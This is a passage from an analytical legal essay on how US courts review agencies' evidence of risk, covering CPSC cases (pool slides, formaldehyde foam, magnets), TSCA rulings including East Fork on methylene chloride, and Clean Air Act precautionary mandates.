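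Antonin Scalia, then a D.C. Circuit judge, went further in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (1984), a dispute over whether bank holding companies could sell data-processing services. He held that when the question is whether the facts support a decision, the substantial evidence test and the arbitrary or capricious test are "one and the same". Substantial evidence means enough evidence for a judge to let a jury decide the point, and Scalia could not conceive of a non-arbitrary factual finding supported by less. In his view, the APA has a separate phrase for formal hearings only because the evidence must then come from the closed record. He added that if substantial evidence were the stricter test, the results would be odd. The Federal Reserve had approved data processing for Citicorp after a formal hearing and for all bank holding companies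 through a general rule, so courts would have to review more closely the decision that affected only Citicorp.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reads the consumer-product statute differently. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), Judge Roney concluded from the legislative history that Congress chose the phrase "substantial evidence" because it wanted closer review than under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Scalia conceded that Congress might have meant this, but he saw little appeal in an "ineffable" standard somewhere between enough evidence for a jury and the weight of the evidence.

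The Fifth Circuit has kept to the stricter reading it applied to EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991). Davis (2000), in *Central and South West Services, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, still called substantial evidence the "higher" standard. That case involved PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had banned except where EPA permits a use. Davis held that EPA needs substantial evidence when it permits a use, but that a company challenging a restriction must show that EPA acted arbitrarily. So Congress can ease an agency's burden by banning something itself and letting the agency make exceptions.

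The disagreement has probably mattered less since *State Farm*, because hard-look review also requires an agency to connect its evidence to its decision. But the disagreement can still determine the outcome when an agency relies on a sensible but untested assumption, as the Commission did with pool slides.

### An untested warning sign

Aqua Slide made 95% of the 350,000 pool slides in use in the United States, and it had asked the Commission for a standard in the hope of avoiding a ban. The main danger was to adults who slid down headfirst and hit the bottom of the pool. The Commission found no more than 11 cases of paraplegia in six years. The industry's trade association put the risk to slide users at about one in 10 million, lower than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning. The Commission issued its first safety standard in 1976, requiring warning signs that mentioned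 paralysis and instructions that recommended deep water for large slides. It also required a chain on the ladder to keep children off, because they might drown in deep water.

Roney rejected Aqua Slide's argument that such a remote risk could not be unreasonable. The test he used multiplies the severity of an injury by its likelihood and weighs the result against the harm a rule does to manufacturers and consumers. Paraplegia is so terrible that almost any measure expected to reduce it might pass, even when the risk is one in 10 million. But when the risk is that small, a rule can prevent only a few injuries, so the Commission needed good evidence that its signs would work.

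The Commission had very little evidence for its slide standard. Nobody had tested the final wording of the warning signs. One member of the trade association's committee had tested an earlier version for two days, and he reported that few readers did more than glance at it and that the signs would be "of limited effectiveness". The requirement covered only new slides, although slides already in use outnumbered a year's production by ten to one. Commission staff expected the standard to cost the industry 20% of its sales over six years, but they released that estimate after the comment period had closed, so the public had no real chance to dispute it. A consultant had tried out a ladder chain on his neighbours' children in his back yard, and he apparently did not think it would stop a child from climbing.

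Roney set aside the signs, the chain and the installation instructions and left the rest of the standard in force. He wrote that it was rational to assume that people would heed the signs, but that "mere rationality is not enough". Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought Roney demanded too much proof. In Wisdom's view, little proof was needed that some adults and teenagers would read a warning and act on it, and evidence that some people would ignore the signs did not show that the signs were useless. He would have rejected them only because the Commission had no reliable evidence of their cost.

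Wisdom was probably right about the signs. With around two cases of paraplegia a year nationwide, no trial could have measured a fall in injuries. But the Commission could easily have tested whether people understood the signs, or whether the word "paralysis" put buyers off. It published a revised standard in December 1978, nine months after the ruling.

### 240 rats and 1,164 homes

The Commission's next big defeat concerned urea-formaldehyde foam, a cheap insulation that installers pumped into the walls of existing houses. The foam gave off formaldehyde gas, especially in the first few months. After a six-year investigation, the CPSC (1982) voted 4 to 1 to ban it in homes and schools. The Commission based the ban on two dangers, cancer and irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, and conceded in court that neither alone would justify it.

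The statute lets challengers sue in the D.C. Circuit or in their home circuit. Challengers to this ban filed in both the D.C. Circuit and the Fifth, and the case ended up in the Fifth, which read the test more strictly. That court struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Clark, 1983).

To estimate the cancer risk, the Commission first needed to know how much formaldehyde people were breathing. It had measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, which suggested an average of 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation. In 103 homes without the foam, the average was 0.03 ppm. Laboratories had also tested nine foam-filled wall panels, which averaged 0.13 ppm.

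The Commission's evidence that formaldehyde causes cancer came from an experiment by the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology. In it, 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week, and after two years 103 had nasal cancer. The Commission then had to extrapolate from that dose to one nearly 180 times lower. It used Global 79, a computer model that produces a range with a 95% chance of containing the true risk, but no most likely figure. For a person who spent 16 hours a day in a foam-insulated home for nine years, the estimated extra risk of cancer was between zero and 51 in a million. Using measurements from the panels instead of the homes, it was between zero and 37 in a million.

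Clark first questioned the data from the homes. People had complained about the foam in 827 of the 1,164, and the industry said that faulty installation had caused many of the high readings there. The Commission did not explain why it had relied so heavily on these homes or why it had not measured a random sample. Clark also objected to the panels, which had spent nine to twelve months under black plastic in an open carport. Two of the nine had raised the average from 0.07 to 0.13 ppm. The Commission pointed out that the homes and the panels gave similar results, but Clark replied that this did not validate either set of data, because neither represented an average home.

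Clark found neither side's cancer evidence conclusive. The industry had submitted 11 studies covering a total of 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. Clark agreed with the Commission that these did not prove formaldehyde safe, because 10,000 people are too few to reveal a risk of about one in 20,000. But he thought that a single experiment on 240 rats had too large a margin of error for a precise estimate, and that 20 more or 20 fewer cancers would have altered the result "drastically". The dose had also varied, often reaching 17 to 20 ppm and once a near-lethal 32.4 ppm. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," he wrote. He questioned some of Global 79's assumptions, including that no dose is free of risk, but did not rule on them because the data going into the model were already inadequate.

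The evidence on irritation failed for the simpler reason that it did not show how often the foam made people ill. The Commission had investigated 350 homes whose occupants reported symptoms, and Clark accepted that the complaints pointed to "a real problem", but complaints cannot establish a rate. To fill that gap, the Commission cited a National Academy of Sciences committee's finding that somewhat less than 20% of people might react to formaldehyde at 0.25 ppm. Clark called this "worth exactly nothing" for the purpose. The committee had not said how severe the reactions would be, and 0.25 ppm was about three times the average in the Commission's own measurements.

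The Commission had even less evidence for banning foam in schools. It had received one complaint about a school, which it had not investigated, and its cancer estimate assumed 16 hours of exposure a day, seven days a week. Clark suspected that the Commission had included schools to avoid using another statute, which covered only household products and would have given the industry a formal hearing with cross-examination.

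The CPSC asked for a rehearing, alleging significant errors of fact and law. The ban ended when the Solicitor General decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court. He assured the Commission that he did not disagree with the merit of its decision, according to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*.

### Did the judges misjudge the toxicology?

The scientific objection to *Gulf South* is that Clark treated an ordinary and rather strong animal study as a weak one. Cancer tests commonly use about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so 240 was a large group. The study found cancer in 103 of the 240 rats, and chance alone would shift that count by 20 or more only about one time in a hundred. A panel of 16 government scientists had examined the study, found it valid and advised the Commission to presume that formaldehyde could cause cancer in people.

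Clark's reasoning about the workers also undercuts his reasoning about the rats. If the human studies were too small to detect the risk, the Commission had to rely on animal studies and can hardly be faulted for doing so. It also didn't claim much precision, since its range started at zero.

The ban would have fallen even if Clark had accepted the rat study, because the Commission still did not know how much formaldehyde people were breathing in a typical home. In a Canadian government study in the record, foam-insulated homes that had prompted inquiries averaged 0.054 ppm, randomly selected foam-insulated homes averaged 0.040, and homes without foam averaged 0.034. So the foam seemed to add 0.020 ppm in the first group but only 0.006 in the random sample. The study did not account for how long ago the foam had been installed, which makes a big difference, but it suggests that relying on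 complaints could exaggerate exposure from the foam several times over. The Commission had six years to measure a random sample of its own.

This is a good defence of the result but not of everything Clark wrote. The passage about the rats was unnecessary, and it could do harm if other judges followed it, because agencies often have only one good animal study of a chemical.

### Magnets, window blinds and baby boxes

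The Commission lost again over a rule limiting the size and strength of small, powerful magnets sold in sets, which can injure or kill a child who swallows them. By then, Zen was the only company still importing and distributing the sets the rule targeted, according to Justia's *Zen Magnets v. Consumer Product Safety Comm'n* (2016). The Tenth Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Denver, struck down the rule in an opinion by Judge Ebel (2016). The Commission had counted injuries from emergency-room reports that often left it unclear whether the magnets came from such a set. The court said the Commission could use the reports, but not in a way that "cloaks its findings in ambiguity and imprecision" (quoted in Reason's *Zen Magnets Wins a Very Rare Victory Over the Consumer Product Safety*). Judge Bacharach dissented. He thought the record adequately supported the findings that injuries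 had risen once the sets came on the market and that the risk was unreasonable, Christophi reported for Courthouse News.

The Commission did more analysis and issued a second rule. It covered any product with loose or separable magnets meant for entertainment, jewellery, mental stimulation or stress relief, according to Quimbee's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). The same court upheld this rule in an opinion by Judge Moritz (2025), who explained that the first rule had failed because of shortcomings in the data behind its cost-benefit analysis.

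In 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down a Consumer Product Safety Commission rule on window blinds with cords, which can strangle small children. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association had sued, and it won because the Commission had not disclosed some of the data behind the rule and had made errors in calculating the costs.

In each of these cases the Commission could have addressed the gap in its evidence by testing the signs, measuring ordinary homes, explaining what the hospital reports could and could not show, or publishing its data on blinds. In *Hodgson*, by contrast, scientists could not determine the precise effect of low asbestos exposure. The gaps also weakened the Commission's case because its statute required the risk to be unreasonable. Judges could not decide whether it was without some idea of how likely the injury was and what the rule would cost, so proof that a product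 sometimes hurts people was not enough.

Congress set different terms for infant products in 2008. It ordered the Commission to issue standards for them, and to make those standards stricter than the industry's voluntary ones where that would further reduce the risk of injury. The Commission does not first have to find that the risk is unreasonable. When it used this power to regulate infant sleep products, a company that sells baby boxes challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Finnbin v. CPSC* (2022).

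## Who decides whether a risk is "unreasonable"?

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 uses the same phrase as the consumer-product law. It requires EPA to regulate a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk" of injury to health or the environment, but it doesn't define "unreasonable". EPA has argued that courts should defer to its experts on whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, decided on 15 September 2026. It treated the phrase as a legal standard for judges to interpret and struck down EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a widely used solvent.

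### The first asbestos ban

TSCA gives EPA a range of measures, from warning labels to outright prohibition. The original Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. In 1989 EPA banned the future manufacture, import, processing and distribution of asbestos in almost all products. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), in an opinion by Judge Smith.

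Smith accepted that asbestos is dangerous. He objected mainly that EPA had compared a near-total ban with doing nothing, and had skipped the measures in between. He read the words "least burdensome" as requiring EPA to consider those measures and show that they would not be enough. He also compared the ban's cost with the number of lives it would save, product by product, and for some products he found the cost per life saved far too high to be reasonable. EPA replied that the ban had other benefits it had not quantified. Smith accepted that such benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can make up for a large shortfall.

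EPA largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under TSCA after that, and in 2016 Congress amended the Act. EPA must now first evaluate, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", meaning the circumstances in which people make, process, use and dispose of it. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must then restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk, and at this stage it weighs costs and considers substitutes. Congress deleted "least burdensome" but kept the substantial-evidence test and the undefined word "unreasonable".

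When the Fifth Circuit reviewed the rule on pool slides, it called a risk unreasonable if the expected injuries outweighed the burden of preventing them. Without cost in that comparison, it is hard to say what makes a real risk unreasonable. EPA could argue that almost any risk of serious harm qualifies, while a manufacturer could argue that people accept small risks all the time.

### What Loper Bright changed

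Until 2024, EPA's answer would have had a good chance of prevailing. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, because the APA requires them to decide questions of law.

*Loper Bright* did not give judges the same role on questions of fact. Within months the D.C. Circuit rejected an attempt to use it against EPA's choice of a toxicity value, as the law firm Morgan Lewis described in *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024). The Fifth Circuit took the same view in *State of Texas v. EPA* (2025), an air pollution case that EPA lost. Mondaq's *The 5th Circuit Rejects EPA's Nonattainment Designations in Texas* quotes the judges as writing that it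 is "not possible" to read *Loper Bright* as "discarding deferential review of agency factfinding".

The justices also recognised that Congress sometimes leaves a decision to an agency. They said that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" give an agency flexibility. When a statute gives that flexibility, a court only checks that the agency has stayed within its limits. So after *Loper Bright*, the outcome of a TSCA case can depend on how a court classifies "unreasonable risk". The court should defer to EPA if the phrase calls for a finding of fact or a judgment that Congress left to the agency, but if the phrase sets a legal standard, the court decides for itself what that standard requires.

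### Two evaluations of one solvent

EPA first used the amended Act on methylene chloride in 2019, with a narrow rule on consumer paint removers that survived a challenge in the Second Circuit. In June 2020, under the first Trump administration, it completed an evaluation of 53 conditions of use. It found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). EPA judged each use separately and assumed that workers wore adequate protective equipment.

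The Biden administration redid the evaluation in 2022 and changed both features. EPA made a single finding for the "whole chemical" and no longer counted protective equipment as reducing the risk. The rule it issued in 2024 banned 40 of the 53 uses, according to Jones (2026), *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. For the other 13, EPA limited workers' exposure to 2 ppm averaged over eight hours and 16 ppm averaged over 15 minutes. OSHA's limits for the same solvent are 25 and 125 ppm.

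Paint companies and the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, sued because they thought the rule was too strict, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, thought it was too weak and sued as well. In May 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court that it would not defend two of its earlier legal positions at oral argument (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). The judges asked about the abandoned policies anyway (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*, 2025).

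### What the Fifth Circuit held in East Fork

All three judges sided with industry, cancelling both the 2022 risk finding and the 2024 rule and sending them back to EPA. According to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the judges rejected the whole-chemical approach because TSCA clearly requires EPA to assess each condition of use, so EPA cannot rely on the risk from some uses to regulate all of them. They also found that EPA had given too little explanation for departing from the procedure it adopted in 2017.

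The holding on protective equipment rests on both law and evidence. The judges thought that wearing a respirator or gloves is plainly one of the circumstances in which people use a solvent, so EPA had to consider it. The companies had submitted evidence during the 2020 evaluation that workers wore adequate equipment, and the judges found that EPA's contrary assumption lacked substantial evidence. They did not hold that EPA must assume everyone is protected. EPA could presumably still find that workers in small workshops seldom wear respirators if the record showed it.

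The most far-reaching part of the opinion concerns the word "unreasonable". EPA had argued that the court should defer to the technical expertise behind its risk finding. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the judges answered that unreasonable risk is "a prudential baseline set by the statute" and not a factual finding. They read laws such as the Clean Air Act as incorporating a precautionary principle, but said that TSCA does not authorise a precautionary approach and that its wording "must allow for some risk" to people who use the solvent or come into contact with it.

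The judges then examined how EPA had calculated its limits. The 16 ppm limit rested on a study of 12 people, and the judges thought EPA had not explained why it set aside other studies. EPA had also based that limit on a "precursor", a bodily change that may come before an illness, instead of on an illness. For the 2 ppm limit, EPA had relied on one study of rats and left out three epidemiological studies of people that seemed to undermine its conclusions about liver damage. The judges accepted that these studies might have limitations, but held that EPA could not exclude their results completely. They called it "irrational" to ignore evidence that contradicted what the agency already believed.

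The Fifth Circuit also counted scientific uncertainty against the finding of risk. National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision* reports that, under the ruling, uncertainty in the data helps determine whether an estimated risk is serious enough to be unreasonable. *Benzene* left open a similar question, whether doubt about a chemical is part of the risk or weakens the proof of it. The Fifth Circuit seems to have decided that doubt weakens the proof, at least where an agency has made one cautious assumption after another.

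The judges also held, though they did not need to, that the bans went beyond what was "necessary". EPA had justified the bans partly by saying it was unclear whether companies could meet such low exposure limits. The judges found no support for this in the record, and thought EPA had not looked hard enough at alternatives to a ban. They did not bring back the "least burdensome" test, but if EPA may do no more than necessary, it will have to explain why a lesser measure would fail, which is close to what Smith demanded in 1991.

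### Did the judges interpret the law or second-guess the science?

Much of *East Fork* is ordinary legal interpretation. The wording of the Act, not toxicology, determines whether EPA must assess each use separately and whether "unreasonable risk" means any risk at all. If EPA could call every risk unreasonable, the word would add nothing to the statute. Stevens made a similar point in *Benzene* when he wrote that a safe workplace need not be risk-free. Congress has also shown in other laws that it knows how to require extra caution.

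A D.C. Circuit ruling from August 2026 suggests that judges can define a threshold themselves and still respect the agency's science. EPA had designated PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, as hazardous under a law on contaminated sites. The law required a "substantial danger", and the court interpreted that phrase independently, as *Loper Bright* requires. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the court held that the danger must be serious and real rather than hypothetical, but need not be certain. The court then upheld the designation based on EPA's extensive scientific record. The case was easier than *East Fork* because the challengers did not dispute that the two chemicals could meet the standard.

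The case against *East Fork* begins with how the judges reviewed the studies. Deciding that TSCA tolerates some risk does not settle whether 12 volunteers are enough to set a 15-minute limit, or whether a good rat study is more reliable than three weak studies of workers. Toxicologists routinely answer such questions, yet even a National Law Review account that is friendly to the outcome says the court "refused to defer to EPA's factual findings". The Fifth Circuit had said a year earlier that deference on facts survived *Loper Bright*. By calling the whole finding a legal baseline, the judges could review its scientific parts more closely than that earlier statement seems to allow.

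The judges were also more forgiving when EPA did less. The Sierra Club complained that EPA had made only a rough screening assessment of the risk to people living next to plants that use the solvent. The judges rejected the complaint, saying that EPA has "ample latitude" to leave out a route of exposure when the science or methodology is undeveloped. This is defensible because EPA works to statutory deadlines and had found that its rule and other laws dealt with most of the risk to those neighbours. But elsewhere in the opinion, the judges counted undeveloped science against the limits EPA had set.

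The comparison with OSHA's limits is weak evidence that EPA was too strict. OSHA cannot set a limit lower than industry can feasibly achieve, even if a significant risk remains, as it did with benzene. A wide gap between the two agencies' limits may mean that EPA was overcautious, or only that OSHA's statute kept it from going lower.

The criticism of how the court treated the studies is stronger for the 2 ppm limit than for the 16 ppm limit. A court that asks why EPA ignored contrary evidence is doing what *State Farm* requires, and the judges said that EPA's explanation for the 16 ppm limit was missing or inadequate. Their ruling on the 2 ppm limit is harder to defend as ordinary review. If the three human studies were too flawed to use, leaving them out was a scientific judgment, and the judges seem to have overruled it while conceding that the flaws might exist. The same court had accepted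 in *Gulf South* that negative studies of workers can be too small to prove a chemical safe.

EPA would probably have lost even with perfect studies, because its whole-chemical approach was enough to invalidate the risk finding. The judges' comments on the studies will matter more when EPA tries again. Its 2020 evaluation assessed each use separately, accounted for protective equipment and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses, so correcting the errors on those two points might leave most of the finding intact. EPA may then have to show why any remaining risk exceeds a baseline that the court described only in general terms.

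TSCA lets a judge make the factual finding directly in one situation, when EPA refuses a citizen's petition to regulate a chemical and the citizen goes to a district court. In a case about fluoride in drinking water, the trial judge found an unreasonable risk and ordered EPA to act. The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 21 May 2026 without deciding whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre is dangerous, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

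### The cases waiting behind East Fork

The parties had until 30 October 2026 to ask the Fifth Circuit for a rehearing and until 14 December to petition the Supreme Court. By late November, there were no reports that any party had done either. EPA had already abandoned part of its defence, so it had little reason to hurry.

Three similar rules are under challenge, and all three cases have slowed down while EPA reconsiders, as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reported:

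- In the Fifth Circuit, the case on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, has been on hold since December 2025. EPA asked for the pause so that it could revise parts of the rule, including a workplace limit of 0.14 ppm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). The judges who hear it must follow *East Fork*, because one panel of that court cannot overrule another.
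- In the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, EPA has asked for a pause until 31 December 2026 in the case on trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent. Two unions had argued that this rule was too weak. In March they asked to drop their own challenge and stay in the case to oppose industry's, as Borst (2026) reported in *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*.
- The Eighth Circuit, based in St. Louis, has paused the case on carbon tetrachloride. EPA has told the judges that it is considering whether *East Fork* affects its plans to amend the rule.

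The Third and Eighth Circuits are free to read TSCA differently. They may never get the chance if EPA rewrites the rules first.

The Fifth Circuit considered asbestos again after EPA banned several uses of chrysotile in 2024. Chrysotile is a form of asbestos that EPA found causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. Chemical companies' associations said the ban went too far, and unions, doctors and public-health groups said it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge because no challenger had proved standing, in an opinion by Judge Engelhardt (2026), *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

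The judges, not EPA, raised the issue a few days before oral argument, and they asked for further briefs afterwards. The industry associations' opening brief had said little more than that they or their members did business affected by the rule. Engelhardt complained that this left the court guessing who the members were and how the rule injured them. The associations later submitted sworn statements, but the court refused to consider them because they were late. The unions and health groups failed because their general claim of increased exposure to asbestos did not show a concrete and imminent injury.

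So the new asbestos ban remains in force, although no court has decided whether it is lawful. Engelhardt expressly declined to say how *East Fork* would have affected the ban.

### Ordering a test takes less proof

EPA can make a manufacturer test a chemical without first finding that it presents an unreasonable risk. It can do so if existing data are insufficient and the chemical "may present" such a risk. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA meets this standard if its suspicion has more than a theoretical basis. EPA can also order tests without suspecting any particular harm if companies make a chemical in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reach people or the environment.

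EPA used the second power on cumene, an industrial chemical used to make phenol and acetone. It first proposed to rely on both quantities and possible genetic damage and cancer, but its final rule relied on quantities alone because manufacturers had cast doubt on the study behind the health concerns. EPA estimated that plants leaked 3 million pounds of cumene into the air each year and that 13.5 million people lived nearby. The manufacturers estimated that 844,000 pounds leaked each year.

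In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), the Fifth Circuit accepted EPA's number. Judge Garwood, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that neither estimate was precise, but he thought the word "substantial" suggested that "rough approximation suffices". He considered EPA's figure a reasonable "ball-park estimate". He rejected only the finding that plants released cumene into water, because EPA had no evidence of it. The court still sent the matter back for EPA to explain what it counted as substantial.

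The same court found EPA's evidence insufficient in 1991 and again in 2026 under the same substantial-evidence standard. It required less evidence in the cumene case because Congress had written "may" into the conditions for testing, and because a test costs an industry far less than a ban. But even requiring a test can take years. A federal advisory committee recommended studying cumene in November 1984, EPA issued its rule in July 1988, and the court ruled in April 1990.

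## What changes when a law orders the agency to err on the side of safety?

When the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's limits on methylene chloride, it contrasted TSCA with laws such as the Clean Air Act, which it read as requiring EPA to take precautions. Lawyers call such wording a precautionary mandate. It lets EPA limit a pollutant that poses a real risk of harm without first proving that the pollutant will hurt anyone. Courts have spent fifty years working out what EPA must still show.

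### Leaded petrol

In the early 1970s the Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Refiners put lead in petrol to stop engines knocking, and cars were by far the largest source of lead in the air. Lead was a known poison, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and EPA could not say how much illness came from petrol alone. In 1973 it nonetheless ordered refiners to cut the average lead content in stages, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979.

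The Ethyl Corporation and other makers of lead additives argued that "will endanger" required much firmer proof of harm. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, pointed out that a person can be in danger without ever coming to harm. He read the statute as requiring a "significant risk of harm", and he treated danger as a combination of probability and severity. A small chance of a terrible injury can therefore endanger the public as much as a large chance of a mild one, so no fixed probability separates danger from safety.

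Wright also relaxed the standard of proof. If a statute is precautionary and the evidence is on the frontiers of science, he wrote, the court "will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and theoretical projections, as long as they were rational. It could also rely on many inconclusive studies that supported the same conclusion, even if no single study was decisive.

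This approach also deals with a chemical that is probably harmless but has a 30% chance of being deadly, a case *Benzene* left open four years later. Under *Ethyl*, EPA could count that 30% chance as part of the danger.

Later events supported Wright. In 1977 Congress endorsed his reading by replacing "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", the wording EPA later used for its finding on greenhouse gases. National health surveys also found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less of it.

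### Bazelon and Leventhal

Two judges in the *Ethyl* majority wrote separately to argue about how judges should handle evidence they are not trained to assess. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" were dangerously unreliable reviewers of mathematics and science. He wanted courts to focus on procedure and make sure that an agency had exposed its data and reasoning to criticism by scientists and the public, because experts would then catch mistakes that a judge would miss.

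Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to review the substance of these decisions, so judges had to learn enough science to do it. He accepted that their role was modest, but he thought it would be better to have no judicial review at all than to have courts lend their authority to rules they did not understand.

Wright's opinion followed Leventhal's method. He went through the lead studies at length, and explained that he did so to educate the court and not to choose between experts. Bazelon's alternative lost most of its force in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Vermont Yankee* that judges may not add procedures to those Congress or the agency has prescribed. Bazelon's worry about judges evaluating science is still relevant, and Clark's treatment of the rat study in *Gulf South* is the sort of mistake he had in mind. Yet a judge with no statistical training could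 see that the Commission's sample of homes was unrepresentative, which procedure alone would not have revealed.

### A margin of safety

The Clean Air Act also requires EPA to set national air-quality standards for common pollutants. Each primary standard must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1978 EPA set one for lead, and it worked backwards from the blood of young children:

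- EPA took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the most that a child could safely have.
- It wanted 99.5% of children to stay below that level. Because children vary, the average had to be no higher than 15.
- It estimated that food, dust and other sources besides air already contributed 12, which left 3 for air.
- It estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds about 2 to a child's blood level. Dividing 3 by 2 gave a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

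The lead industry objected to the first step, arguing that EPA could protect people only against clearly harmful effects. At around 30 micrograms, lead begins to interfere with haemoglobin production, but a child at that level usually has no symptoms. In *Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, again in an opinion by Wright, held that Congress wanted EPA to act before it could conclusively show that an effect was harmful. A margin of safety would have little purpose if it covered only proven harms.

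The industry also complained that EPA had been cautious at several points in the calculation instead of adding a single safety margin at the end. Wright thought either method was acceptable because Congress had left the choice to EPA. In *East Fork*, by contrast, the judges counted a series of cautious assumptions against the agency.

### Costs, and killer fog

*Lead Industries* also held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. The Supreme Court agreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a challenge to new limits on ozone and fine particles. Justice Scalia found the instruction to protect public health clear, and he refused to read vague terms elsewhere in the Act as permission to weigh cost.

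The harder issue was whether Congress had given EPA any real guidance. Scientists knew of no entirely harmless level of ozone or fine particles. The D.C. Circuit had complained in 1999 that EPA's approach therefore left it free to choose any limit from zero to "a hair below" the levels in London's killer fog, the smog that killed thousands of people in 1952. The court held that EPA's loose reading of the Act made it an unconstitutional grant of legislative power.

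Scalia disagreed. He read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and he thought this gave EPA enough guidance because the Court had upheld much vaguer laws. All nine justices agreed that the provision was constitutional and that EPA could not consider costs. Justice Breyer added that the Act does not require EPA to eliminate every risk and that EPA can consider which risks the public ordinarily tolerates.

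In principle, that reading limits how strict a standard can be. But the limit gives little guidance, because "necessary" is hard to apply to a pollutant that does some harm at every level. States do consider cost later, when they decide which sources of pollution to control and how.

The D.C. Circuit's 1999 opinion also held that EPA had to consider a health benefit of ozone near the ground, and the Supreme Court left that holding in place. This ozone damages lungs, but it also blocks some ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. So an agency with a mandate to protect health cannot ignore the ways its own rule might damage health.

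### Vinyl chloride

The Clean Air Act once required limits with an "ample margin of safety" for pollutants classed as hazardous. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer, and scientists had not identified a safe dose. EPA told factories to reduce their emissions as far as available technology allowed. It later proposed to go further, but withdrew the proposal in 1985, saying the extra reduction would cost too much.

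In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the environmental group argued that when nobody knows a safe level, the only limit with an ample margin of safety is zero. EPA claimed that it could base the limit on cost and technology. The full D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected both positions. Judge Robert Bork, following *Benzene*, wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk. A limit of zero would have closed much of the industry, and he found no sign that Congress had intended that.

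But EPA had never decided what level was safe, and Bork sent the matter back for it to do so in two steps. EPA first had to identify an acceptable level of risk from the health evidence alone. It could then consider cost and technology in setting a stricter limit to provide the ample margin. (For ordinary air-quality standards, EPA may not consider cost at any stage.) In 1989 EPA said that at the first step it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and that at the second it would try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

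The history of this provision suggests that a very strict mandate can lead an agency to regulate less. EPA feared that listing a carcinogen would force it to close factories, and in twenty years it regulated only seven hazardous pollutants. Congress abandoned the approach in 1990 and told EPA to start with limits that the best-performing plants already met.

### Fine particles in 2026

The most detailed recent application of the mandate is the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on 26 June. It concerned fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from sources such as wildfires, engines and power plants. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. AP (2026) reported that EPA estimated this would prevent 4,500 premature deaths.

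Just over three years earlier, under the first Trump administration, EPA had reviewed the evidence and kept the limit at 12. Its scientific advisory committee was divided, and some members saw "substantial uncertainty" in the link between particles and deaths. The Administrator averaged the pollution levels across the main American studies and kept the existing limit because the average, 13.5, was above it.

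In 2024 a new Administrator used a different method. He looked for the lowest long-term average at which a key study had found harm, which was 9.3, and set the limit just below it. He also had new studies that controlled better for other causes of illness. All the committee's members now thought 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. Only two of them had served on the earlier committee, and one of those two had favoured 12 at the time.

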